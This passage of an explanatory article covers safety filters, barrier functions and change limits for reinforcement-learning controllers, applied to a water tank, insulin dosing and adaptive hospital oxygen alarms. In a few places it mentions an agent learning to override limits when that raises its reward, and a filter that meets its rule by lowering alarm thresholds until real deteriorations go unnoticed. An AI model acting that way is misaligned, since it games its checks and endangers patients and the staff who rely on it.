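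$$a \le \kappa\,(10 - x).$$

With κ = 0.5, the inflow can be at most 2 at level 6 and at most 1 at level 8.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) was an early paper to combine barrier functions with reinforcement learning. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) uses them with an agent that turns a spacecraft that must not point in certain directions. A filter applies the allowed torque closest to the one the agent chose. It uses a slightly smaller safe set than the real one because the spacecraft keeps turning between checks.

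A simple barrier function can conflict with a change limit. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the tank is at level 6 after an inflow of 3. The filter accepts another inflow of 3, because the maximum is 3.2. At level 9, the maximum drops to 0.8, but the change limit requires an inflow of at least 2. With κ = 0.5, the filter restricts the inflow earlier, but at level 7 after an inflow of 3, no inflow satisfies both limits, even though inflows of 2, then 1, then 0 would keep the tank safe.

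The remedy is to include the previous inflow in the barrier function:

$$h = 10 - x - \frac{a(a-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the term "inner safe set" for the smaller region in which a controller with limited inputs can keep the system. In *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (2022), bounding a controller's inputs made the safe set much smaller.

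The filter's tuning also matters, as *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found for a simulated aircraft. The commanded angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was 20 degrees, above the safety limit of 15. One filter setting intervened so sharply that the actuator reached its maximum speed, which left the filter close to having no solution. A gentler setting also kept the aircraft within the safety limit, without driving the actuator to its maximum speed.

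A filter needs a fast way to find out whether any allowed action is safe. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, provide one for a single linear safety condition, $c_1u_1 + \dots + c_nu_n \ge b$. Each input $u_i$ must lie in its allowed interval, from $\ell_i$ to $h_i$. A safe action exists exactly when

$$b \le \sum_i \max(c_i\ell_i,\; c_ih_i).$$

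The sum on the right sets every input to whichever end of its interval helps safety most. If even that isn't enough, nothing is.

Suppose two pumps fill the tank with inflows of 3 and 2, and the total must fall from 5 to 4. The first pump may change by 1 and the second by only 0.2. Cutting each by 0.5 would exceed the second pump's limit, so the algorithm sets that pump to 1.8 and takes the remaining 0.8 from the first, which falls to 2.2. If the total had to fall to 3, there would be no solution, since the lowest allowed total is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. For $n$ inputs, the algorithm needs at most $n$ such rounds when the proposal is within every input's interval, so a designer can bound the work in advance. A general-purpose solver may stop without an answer because no safe action exists or because the calculation failed. Autenrieb and colleagues' method distinguishes these cases, and reports a third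 result when rounding errors make it impossible to tell whether a safe action exists.

They also caution that finding a safe action now doesn't ensure that one will exist at the next step, which is how the filter with κ = 0.8 failed. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for linear systems that can certify in advance a region where the filter will always have a solution. One of its examples is the double integrator, the continuous counterpart of the tank, in which a controller adjusts how fast a position changes.

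### Predictive filters

A predictive filter makes a new plan at every step, so the designer doesn't have to find a large safe set beforehand. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) introduced the approach, and *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. The filter receives the current state and the agent's proposal.
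2. It looks for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. All the actions and predicted states must stay within their limits.
3. The last predicted state must lie in a terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
4. The device executes the first action, and the filter starts again.

This is a special case of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and executes only the first step, as *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) explains. The designer can add the change limit as a condition on each pair of successive actions in the plan.

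For the tank, the terminal set contains every level up to 10 with an inflow of 0. The planning horizon must be long enough to reach this set under the change limit. If the level is 1 after an inflow of 3, a filter that plans three steps ahead without a terminal set accepts an inflow of 4, because inflows of 4, 3 and 2 bring the level to 5, 8 and 10. The next inflow can't be below 1, so the tank then overflows. With the terminal set, the same filter is safe but too strict. It never accepts an inflow above 2, because a plan that starts with 3 needs a fourth step to reach zero. To allow inflows up to $a_{\max}$, the filter must plan $a_{\max}/\delta + 1$ steps ahead, so halving δ nearly doubles the horizon.

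A filter may also fail to find a plan in time. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) deals with this by having the filter store the rest of its last safe plan. For example, a filter that accepts an inflow of 3 at level 3 also stores the inflows 2, 1 and 0 to fall back on. The paper proves that if the filter accepts the agent's first action, the system stays safe at every later step. The proof requires stored plans to end in a known safe set, which many robots can reach by slowing down.

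### Planning before training starts

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, do the planning before the agent begins to learn, because planning at every step is often too slow for devices that make many decisions a second. They use a mathematical model of the device to find all the combinations of state and action from which it can continue to satisfy its constraints. During training and afterwards, a filter changes any proposed action outside this set to one inside it. They count a state as unsafe if it breaks a constraint or if the device has passed a "point of no return", as the tank has at level 8 after an inflow of 3.

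Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom, meaning that a single quantity, such as an angle, describes its position. They report that the agent explored successfully and settled on a stable policy. A hardware test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but one degree of freedom is the easiest case for an offline calculation. A grid with 100 values each for position, speed and action needs a million entries. A change limit adds the previous action, which raises the number to 100 million, and a second joint would raise it to $10^{16}$. Robots with many joints therefore need a more compact description of the safe set, or a filter that plans while the robot is running.

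### Learning what is safe without breaking the rule

An agent may have to learn which actions are safe without ever taking an unsafe one. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, prove how well an algorithm can do this. The agent acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. It doesn't know the probabilities of the next state or the safety cost of each step, and its observations of that cost are noisy. The cost must never exceed a fixed ceiling.

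They measure performance by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best policy that is always safe. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a transition and $\Delta_c$ is a parameter related to the safety constraint. A hundred times as many episodes raise this bound only tenfold, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

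They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than the larger of $dH\sqrt{K}$ and $H/\Delta_c^2$, so some dependence on $\Delta_c$ is unavoidable. The algorithm's regret grows with the number of episodes at close to the best possible rate, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $H^2$, which is large for long episodes. With 24 steps per episode, it is 576.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode and marks the states it estimates to be safe. It then considers only actions whose possible next states are all marked. Because this restricts exploration, the algorithm gives a bonus to choices that reduce its uncertainty, including uncertainty about earlier and later steps.

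The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Transition probabilities and safety costs are linear functions of known features, with unknown weights.
- The agent knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how probable they are. Without this knowledge, it might rule out the best action for ever or walk into an unsafe state.
- The agent knows one safe way to get through an episode and the safety costs along it. Otherwise, nothing could protect it in the first episode.

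For the tank, the known safe policy could be to leave the inflow at zero. The assumptions fit a hospital patient poorly. A state counts as possible if its probability is above zero, and almost any reading can follow almost any dose. Under that definition, a patient might have no safe treatment. A designer could exclude very unlikely outcomes, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

### When safety needs a larger change than δ

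If the safe set accounts for the change limit and the model is correct, a system that starts in the set never needs a forbidden change. A conflict therefore means that something has gone wrong. For example, the system may have started from an unsafe pair, a pump may have delivered more than the program requested, or someone may have changed the setting by hand. Several fallbacks are possible for the tank at level 8 after an inflow of 3:

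| Fallback | Next inflows | Highest level | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last inflow | 3, 3, 3, … | Rises without end | 0 |
| Slow down as fast as δ allows | 2, 1, 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Exceed δ as little as possible | 1.67, 0.33, 0 | 10 | 1.33 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Keeping the last inflow, the natural fallback for a clamp, is the worst choice here.

Which rule the program should break depends on why the change limit exists. If a valve can't move any faster, the program can't break the change limit, and the best it can do is slow down at the full rate and sound an alarm. If the limit exists to reduce wear or to avoid surprising staff, the program should break it to prevent a flood. The choice is harder when the limit prevents changes that are dangerous in themselves, such as sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor. The designer and clinicians then have to compare the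 two harms in advance, as they do for late rescue.

When the ordinary limit has to give way in an emergency, the designer can still cap the change with a second, larger limit, and allow these larger changes in only one direction. If the tank's inflow could fall by 2 in an emergency, inflows of 1 and 0 would stop the level at 9. The emergency limit also bounds the damage when the shield is wrong, for example because a sensor has failed. The shield should still use the ordinary δ to decide which proposals are safe. Otherwise, the agent could fill the tank faster and routinely rely on the emergency cut to stop it.

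The two checks also have to work together. Suppose the shield outputs an inflow of 1, and a separate clamp then raises it to 2 because the last inflow was 3. The level reaches 10 and then 11, even though the shield's output was correct. If the clamp runs before the shield, the shield's correction can break the change limit without anyone noticing. Giving a single program both limits is safer, as Autenrieb and colleagues do by building the change limit into each input's interval.

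Some filters settle the conflict by compromise. *FAITH* trains its network to minimise a weighted sum of the predicted safety violation and the distance from the agent's proposal. When no action is acceptable, the network still sends the device a command, and the weight determines how far that command departs from the proposal. The program should record when a command fails the safety test, because it looks like any other command. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a more explicit fallback, in which the filter guides the system back into the safe set from a larger outer set.

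The designer should also decide who may override each limit. The agent shouldn't be able to, since it could learn to do so whenever a large change increased its reward. A trained operator may need to override both limits, and the program should record who did so and why, and immediately check the new pair of inflow and level. If an operator sets the inflow to 4 and the level reaches 5, the tank is still half empty, but the fastest allowed slowdown would bring the level to 11. The program can warn the operator then, several steps before the tank overflows.

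### Wrong models and the cost of caution

A change limit depends only on the settings, but a shield also depends on a forecast. Suppose the tank's pump delivers 50% more than the program requests, and the shield's forecast doesn't account for this. The agent again starts with an empty tank and proposes the largest increase each time. The shield allows requests of 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the level reaches 10.5 on the fifth step. The shield measures the true level at every step, but its forecast of how much the next request will add is too low.

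*Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that verified safety controllers are often sensitive to changes in the dynamics that their designers assumed. The usual protection is to plan for the worst plausible error. If the designer assumes that the pump may deliver up to 50% too much, the condition becomes

$$x + 1.5\,\frac{a(a-\delta)}{2\delta} \le 10.$$

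The shield must also multiply the next inflow by 1.5 when it predicts the level. The faulty pump then fills the tank to 9 and stops, so the margin works. But with whole-number inflows, an accurate pump also stops at 9 and leaves a tenth of the tank unused, because the shield can't rule out that a request of 1 would add 1.5.

Better information can make a shield less restrictive. The drone study with the return test achieves this by refining its model of disturbances during flight, but a model refined in calm air may leave too small a margin for a gust. A cautious shield can also hinder the task by repeatedly interrupting it. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an agent that guarantees zero violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The method significantly reduced the number of emergency stops by replacing or adjusting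 actions before a stop became necessary. The paper also demonstrates the method on a six-joint robot arm working near people.

Even with a correct model, a shield protects only the quantities in its safety rule. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within bounds but could significantly change how the aircraft responded while the filter was active. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) shows that a filter can satisfy its own rule while causing another part of the system's state to grow without bound. A shield on a tank could do this by diverting water into a second tank that nobody monitors. An alarm shield that kept the forecast number of alarms below a ceiling could lower the threshold until the monitor missed real deteriorations.

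## Adjusting alarm thresholds and monitoring intensity for patients

A hospital monitor comes with default alarm limits for each vital sign, which nurses can change for each patient. But most hospitals accept the factory settings for heart rate and oxygen saturation, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency.

An unsuitable limit can cause many alarms. In the Kenyan newborn unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, the default oxygen limits were 85% and 96%, and half of all readings fell outside them, mostly above 96%. An upper limit makes sense for babies on extra oxygen, who can receive too much. The study protocol recommended switching it off for other babies, but staff didn't always do so. Also, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The study cites an earlier finding that a 15-second delay can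 cut the number of alarms by 70%, so a hospital should consider a delay before it lets an agent control the threshold.

### How many alarms need no action

An alarm is actionable if staff need to intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse deterioration. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care were actionable (*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*). The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent syntheses.

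A non-actionable alarm can still be correct, as when a patient's oxygen saturation dips and recovers without help. The figures also depend on what counts as an intervention. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote rules for labelling recorded alarms by what staff did next, such as increasing the oxygen or changing a drug dose. Examining the patient doesn't count as an intervention, so an alarm that brings a nurse to the bedside may be labelled non-actionable even if the visit was useful. An alarm that staff wrongly ignored gets the same label. An agent that treated every such alarm as false could learn to silence warnings of real events.

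Koomen, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*, counted 100 to 120 alarms per nurse in an eight-hour shift from patient monitors alone, or about one every four minutes. Better thresholds can't prevent all alarms, because some signal a problem with the equipment rather than the patient. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports that these technical alarms made up 85% of the 396,011 alarms recorded in three Swedish departments in two months.

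### How false alarms lead to missed events

Staff who hear too many unnecessary alarms respond to them more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo, 69 said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. In the Swedish departments, the median time to confirm one class of alarm rose by a second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour, or about ten seconds for fifty extra alarms. Staff may also have been slower because busy hours bring more patients.

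Alarm fatigue changes the cost-ratio rule for deciding when to warn. Let $q$ be the probability that staff respond in time to an alarm for a real event, and let $F$ be the expected cost of the later events they miss because of one more false alarm. Warning is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}+F}{C_{\text{false}}+F+q\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

With penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed event, the cut-off was about 2% without fatigue. Suppose each false alarm makes a nurse 1 percentage point less likely to respond for the rest of the shift, and an average of 0.5 real events will occur in that time. Then $F$ is 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25. If $q$ is 0.6, the cut-off rises to 1.25/31.25, or 4%. The best threshold therefore depends on how staff have been responding, so the agent's state should include recent false alarms and response times.

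A less sensitive alarm can lead to fewer missed events if staff respond to more of its warnings. Suppose an alarm with a threshold of 90% gives a warning for 95% of real events, but staff respond in time to only 60% of the warnings. Patients then get help in 57% of events. If a threshold of 88% gives a warning for 85% of events and staff respond in time to 80% of them, patients get help in 68%. If staff still respond to only 60%, patients get help in 51%. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that it is unknown whether removing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue, so a hospital can't assume that staff will respond to more of the remaining warnings.

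Koomen and colleagues warn that simply widening the alarm limits is likely to make monitoring less safe. They argue that the limits should follow each patient's condition and that staff should help set them.

### Learning each patient's limits

Piri, Huh and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized Dynamic Patient Monitoring Under Alarm Fatigue*, include alarm fatigue in a model that sets alarms for individual patients. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, so the decision-maker can't see the whole state. The hidden part is the range of readings that is safe for a particular patient. For example, a heart rate of 105 is probably fine for someone whose normal rate is 100, but a sudden rise to 100 is probably dangerous for someone whose normal rate is 60 (University of Calgary, *Haskayne researcher promotes patient safety and nurses' well-being*, 2023).

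The model starts with probabilities for each patient's safe limits and updates them with Bayes' rule during the hospital stay. Suppose, in an invented example, that a patient's lower oxygen limit is equally likely to be 90% or 86%. The reading falls to 88%, an alarm sounds, and a nurse finds the patient well. If that would happen 20% of the time with a true limit of 90% and 90% of the time with a true limit of 86%, the probability of the lower limit rises from 50% to

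$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.2\times0.5} \approx 82\%.$$

A program that used the more probable limit as its threshold could lower that threshold from 90% to 86% after a single visit. Bayesian learning does not cap the size of such changes, so a designer who wants a cap has to add one.

In a numerical case study based on intensive-care data, the method significantly reduced the risk of harm compared with current ways of setting alarms. The researchers calculated this reduction rather than measuring it on a ward, so it depends on how accurately the model describes staff reactions to false alarms. Piri shadowed nurses in a Vancouver hospital to observe these reactions.

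A simpler approach is to set the limits from a patient's first day of readings. *Addressing vital sign alarm fatigue using personalized alarm thresholds* used the 1st and 99th percentiles of each patient's heart rate on that day. On recorded data, this would have cut low-rate alarms by up to 50% and high-rate alarms by up to 44%. The personal limits caught 62% of the cases labelled as real (the sensitivity) but also gave an alarm in 51% of the cases labelled as false (a specificity of 49%). Random alarms in 51% of all cases would have caught 51% of the real ones, so the personal limits were only modestly better than chance.

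### Deciding when to monitor a patient closely

An agent can also adjust how closely staff monitor patients at home. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns to do this while patients are using the service.

In the model, a patient's health is a whole number from 0 (critical) to a maximum $H$. In each period, the patient is under ordinary monitoring ($o$) or intensive monitoring ($i$). Health rises one level with probability $\lambda_o$ or $\lambda_i$, respectively, and otherwise falls one level. A patient at the top level who improves stays there. Intensive monitoring gives a better chance of improvement because it includes the care that closer observation makes possible.

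Each period has a cost, $C_o$ or $C_i$, which can stand for the burden on the patient or the work for staff. Reaching level 0 costs $C_c$ and ends the monitoring. For levels below the top, the lowest expected cost is

$$V(h)=\min_{a\in\{o,\,i\}}\Big\{C_a+\gamma\big[\lambda_a V(h+1)+(1-\lambda_a)V(h-1)\big]\Big\}, \qquad V(0)=C_c.$$

Comparing the two options shows that intensive monitoring is better when

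$$\gamma(\lambda_i-\lambda_o)\big[V(h-1)-V(h+1)\big] > C_i-C_o.$$

The left side is the benefit of a better chance of improvement. This benefit is large near the critical level and tends to shrink as health improves, so the best policy usually gives intensive monitoring to patients at or below a threshold and ordinary monitoring to everyone else. Raising the threshold is therefore more cautious, as it is for the oxygen alarm.

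Tamizholi and colleagues prove that a threshold policy is best when $H$ is large and future costs are discounted heavily enough. Their sufficient condition on γ amounts to $\gamma+\gamma^2 \le 1/(1-\lambda_o)$. The simulations use γ = 0.9 and $\lambda_o$ = 0.2, which make the left side 1.71 and the right side 1.25, so the proof doesn't cover them. However, the paper cites earlier numerical experiments that support threshold policies.

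The program doesn't know the probabilities or the monitoring costs, so it starts with a guess for each, called a prior. A prior weight $n_0$ makes each guess count as much as $n_0$ real observations. The program then repeats these steps in every epoch, a fixed period such as ten days or a month:

1. It updates its estimates of the probabilities and costs from all the data so far.
2. It calculates the best threshold for those estimates.
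3. If that threshold is very high or very low, it sometimes uses a more moderate one, so that it collects data on both kinds of monitoring.
4. It applies the chosen threshold to every patient for the whole epoch and records what happens.

In the simulations, thresholds above 17 or below 4 count as extreme, on a scale that goes up to 20. The program replaces an extreme threshold with 17 or 4 with probability $0.95k^{-1/3}$ in epoch $k$. That probability is 95% in the first epoch and 47.5% in the eighth. The paper proves that, under standard conditions, the threshold eventually settles at the best value.

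### What the safety theorem guarantees

A safety theorem covers the time before the threshold settles. Each prior must err in the cautious direction by at least a margin $m$. For example, the prior for the cost of intensive monitoring must be too low, which makes the program use more of it. Let α be the acceptable chance of failure, σ² a measure of the noise in the data, and ε an error in the estimates that is small enough to leave the best threshold unchanged. If

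$$n_0 \ge \frac{\sigma^2\ln(4/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon(m+\varepsilon)},$$

then with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold is never below the best one in any epoch. With σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.02 and $m$ = 0.05, a prior weight of 392 keeps the chance of failure below 5%, and a weight of 535 keeps it below 1%. A hospital can't check the margins exactly, because it would need to know the true values that the program is trying to learn.

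The theorem compares the program with the best policy, under which patients can still become critical. Which policy is best also depends on the costs. If a hospital sets $C_c$ too low, the best threshold will be too low as well.

In the simulations, a patient's health had a 20% chance of improving under ordinary monitoring and a 55% chance under intensive monitoring. Ordinary monitoring cost nothing, intensive monitoring cost 25 per period, and reaching the critical level cost 50,000. The best threshold was 12, and the program started with a threshold of 16. Each epoch had 75 periods, spread over the patients. The table shows how many of 100 runs used a threshold below each level in at least one epoch.

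| Prior weight | Below 12 | Below 11 | Below 10 | Below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A heavier prior clearly made the program safer. However, the simulations don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the prior for the cost of ordinary monitoring equalled the true value, leaving no margin. All the patients were simulated, and the chance of improvement was the same at every level of health. The model also leaves out fatigue. In a real service, putting more patients under intensive monitoring might reduce the attention each one gets, but in the model it doesn't. Tamizholi and colleagues name tests on real patient data as the next step.

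### Why a strong prior is not a change limit

A heavy prior slows learning, but it doesn't limit how far the threshold can move from one epoch to the next. After $n$ observations with $k$ improvements, the estimate of a probability with prior $\lambda_p$ is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n_0\lambda_p+k}{n_0+n}.$$

With a prior weight of 100, ten observations can change the estimate by at most 10/110, or about 0.09. But the threshold changes in steps, so a tiny change in the estimate can move the threshold by a whole level.

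The cost estimates can move much further, because costs can be larger than 1. In the simulations, the prior for the cost of intensive monitoring was 0.5 and the true cost was 25. With a prior weight of 100, ten observations of 25 raise the estimate from 0.5 to 2.7. In the paper, an initial cost estimate of 0.5 gives a threshold of 16, and an estimate of 2 gives 14. If the other estimates stay the same, ten observations can therefore lower the threshold by at least two levels, which would move all patients at levels 15 and 16 to ordinary monitoring at once.

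A prior weight of 1,000 does not prevent the same early drop, because a full epoch of 75 such observations still raises the estimate to 2.2. It also slows learning, because the program would need about 18,600 observations to bring the estimate within 5% of the true cost, compared with 186 for a weight of 10.

Exploration can also change the threshold immediately. If the calculated threshold is 20, the program uses 17 with probability 95% in the first epoch and chooses randomly again in each later epoch. The threshold can therefore switch between 17 and 20 while the calculated value stays at 20.

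A designer could clamp the threshold to within one level of its previous value. The safety guarantee would still hold, because the clamped value always lies between the previous threshold and the unclamped new one, so if both are at or above the best threshold, the clamped value is too. The program should still settle at the best threshold, though more slowly, because moving one level from either end of the scale is enough to put some patients under each kind of monitoring.

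### Limits on an insulin setting

Shi, Dassau and Doyle (2018), in *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas*, limit the size of each change. An artificial pancreas uses a glucose sensor, a pump and a program to deliver insulin automatically. One of its settings, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. With a ratio of 10, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate needs 6 units.

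The program can change the ratio by at most 30% at a time and normally keeps each new setting for a week. The predicted average glucose after a meal can change by at most 12 mg/dl. The program never lowers the ratio below the highest value that has already caused a risk of low blood glucose.

The program can enforce the 30% limit and the floor exactly, but the 12 mg/dl limit depends on a forecast, as a shield does. The program makes the forecast by fitting a straight line to the results of earlier settings, and if the line is wrong, glucose can change by more than 12 mg/dl.

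The 30% limit lets the insulin dose rise more than it can fall, although too much insulin is the more urgent danger. From a ratio of 10, the next ratio can be anything from 7 to 13, so the dose for the 60-gram meal can rise from 6 units to 8.6 (43%) but fall only to 4.6 (23%). The other two limits partly offset this.

The researchers tested the method for 24 simulated weeks on 111 virtual adults. When the starting settings gave too little insulin, the median time with glucose in the target range rose from 41.1% to 88.1%. When the background insulin was too high, the median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 15.7% to zero. The researchers didn't test a version without the limits, so the results don't show how much the limits contributed.

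The program uses Bayesian optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. It models how earlier settings performed to choose the next one, but does not learn a policy that responds to the patient's state from moment to moment. A program can enforce the 30% limit the same way with either method.

### Testing a change before adopting it

A program can also check that a new policy is unlikely to do more harm than the current one before adopting it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of harm $g$, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk α. The algorithm must then choose policies so that

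$$\mathbb{P}\big[g(\text{chosen policy}) \le 0\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The algorithm uses statistical tests to meet this condition, and keeps the current policy if it can't find a better one that passes.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, with low blood glucose as the harm. In 200 trials, their algorithm never adopted a policy that made low blood glucose more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood glucose. With three to six months of data, the Seldonian algorithm could also improve on the original treatment. (No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.)

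The test limits a policy's average harm, but not the size of any single change. A policy that passes could still move an alarm threshold by 7 points in an hour if it rarely did so. A change limit prevents such jumps but can't detect a policy that does harm in small steps, so a designer may want both the test and the limit.

Testing an alarm policy for missed events takes a lot of data because these events are rare. If no events are missed in $n$ patient-days, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that the policy misses fewer than one event per 500 patient-days, a hospital would need about 1,500 patient-days without a miss.

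### A design for the oxygen alarm

This design for the hourly oxygen alarm combines several of the methods above. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not clinical advice.

The agent's state includes recent readings and their quality, the patient's diagnosis and oxygen treatment, the current threshold, and the threshold a nurse last confirmed. It also includes recent false alarms and how quickly staff responded.

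The reward subtracts 50 for each missed event, 1.25 for each false alarm (including 0.25 for its effect on later responses) and 0.4 per point of change. It gives the agent no bonus when no alarm sounds. Reviewers identify missed events from patients' charts, whether or not an alarm sounded.

**Limits.** The range limit is 85% to 92%. The threshold can fall by 0.5 points an hour and rise by 2.5, because loosening the alarm should be slow and tightening it fast. It also can't fall more than 2 points below the last confirmed value, $a_{\text{conf}}$. The lowest and highest settings that the clamp allows are

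$$\ell_t=\max(85,\; a_{t-1}-0.5,\; a_{\text{conf}}-2), \qquad h_t=\min(92,\; a_{t-1}+2.5).$$

The clamp is also active during training. The policy doesn't learn on the ward, and the hospital tests each new version before installing it.

**Staff override.** A nurse can set any threshold immediately. The agent then makes no changes for four hours, and takes over again only if the threshold is inside the range limit. If the sensor slips or the program can't read the threshold from the monitor, the threshold stays where it is and the program alerts the nurse.

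The program logs each proposal, the executed setting, and any limit that changed the proposal. It also logs every override and the reason for it.

Suppose a nurse confirms 90% at noon. The patient is stable until late afternoon and then begins to deteriorate:

| Time | Proposal | Executed setting | Reason for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 86% | 89.5% | Limit on decreases |
| 14:00 | 86% | 89% | Limit on decreases |
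| 15:00 | 86% | 88.5% | Limit on decreases |
| 16:00 | 86% | 88% | Both the limit on decreases and the last confirmed value |
| 17:00 | 86% | 88% | Last confirmed value |
| 18:00 | 92% | 90.5% | Limit on increases |
| 19:00 | 92% | 92% | None |

Without the limits, the threshold would have been 86% all afternoon and 92% by 18:00. With them, it was closer to the confirmed value when the patient began to deteriorate, but it took an hour longer to reach 92%. On a monitor that accepts only whole percentages, the limit on decreases would be 1 point every two hours.

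The lower threshold in the afternoon can still delay an alarm or prevent it from sounding. If a patient's saturation falls by 1 point a minute, an alarm set at 88% sounds two minutes later than one set at 90%. If the reading stops at 89%, the alarm set at 88% doesn't sound at all. The limit tied to the confirmed value also depends on nurses checking the patient before they confirm the threshold. If they confirm it every four hours without checking, it can still drift down to 85%.

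### Evidence needed before use on patients

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes six stages of evidence:

1. Clinicians check that the state, actions and reward make sense.
2. Researchers check whether past records can support a fair comparison.
3. They estimate how well the policy would do.
4. They test it under changed conditions and on different groups of patients.
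5. They study it in use.
6. The hospital keeps monitoring it after adoption.

Zhao also argues that designers shouldn't express firm clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, which supports putting the limits in the clamp.

Past records are more useful for setting alarm thresholds than for choosing drug doses. If a hospital has stored the oxygen readings, a program can calculate when each threshold would have triggered an alarm. In the sepsis studies, researchers could not calculate how a patient would have responded to a different dose. But records don't show how staff would have responded to alarms that never sounded, or whether a quieter ward would have made them more attentive. Researchers can simulate these reactions, though an inaccurate model of the staff could make a harmful policy look safe.

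The next step is a silent trial, in which the program runs on live data and records its proposals while the monitors keep their usual thresholds. The trial tests the software, including how it handles lost messages and loose sensors. It also shows how often the clamp would correct the agent and whether the agent would have missed events that staff noticed. In the following stage, nurses see each proposal and decide whether to accept it. Their refusals can reveal information that the agent lacks.

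Only a controlled trial can show whether the agent makes patients better off. Researchers should assign whole wards at random to the agent or to usual care, because a nurse who hears fewer alarms from one patient may respond faster to another on the same ward. The main outcome should be missed events or harm to patients, not the number of alarms.

Such a trial would have to be large. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates of missed events in the two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

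$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(r_1+r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

patient-days in each group. To tell 2 missed events per 1,000 patient-days from 3, each group would need about 39,200 patient-days, or just over four months on ten full wards with 30 beds each. Assigning whole wards raises the number further, because patients on the same ward share the same staff.

University of Calgary's *Turning down the noise* (2025) reports that Piri's team is testing and refining an adaptive alarm system with clinicians. Digital Supercluster's *Beyond the Noise* describes a Canadian project, led by the device maker Medtronic, to reduce unnecessary oxygen alarms. The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 sets general requirements and tests for medical alarm systems. Automatic adjustment also has a precedent in a riskier setting, insulin delivery. Shi, Dassau and Doyle note that the first commercial hybrid artificial pancreas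 approved by the US Food and Drug Administration adjusts background insulin by itself.

After adoption, a hospital still needs to watch for changes in its patients, staffing and equipment. If such a change made the agent's proposals worse, overrides and clamp corrections would probably become more common. The hospital can decide in advance how many should trigger a return to fixed thresholds. Missed events may be too rare to give an early warning, so reviewers should keep checking a random sample of charts.
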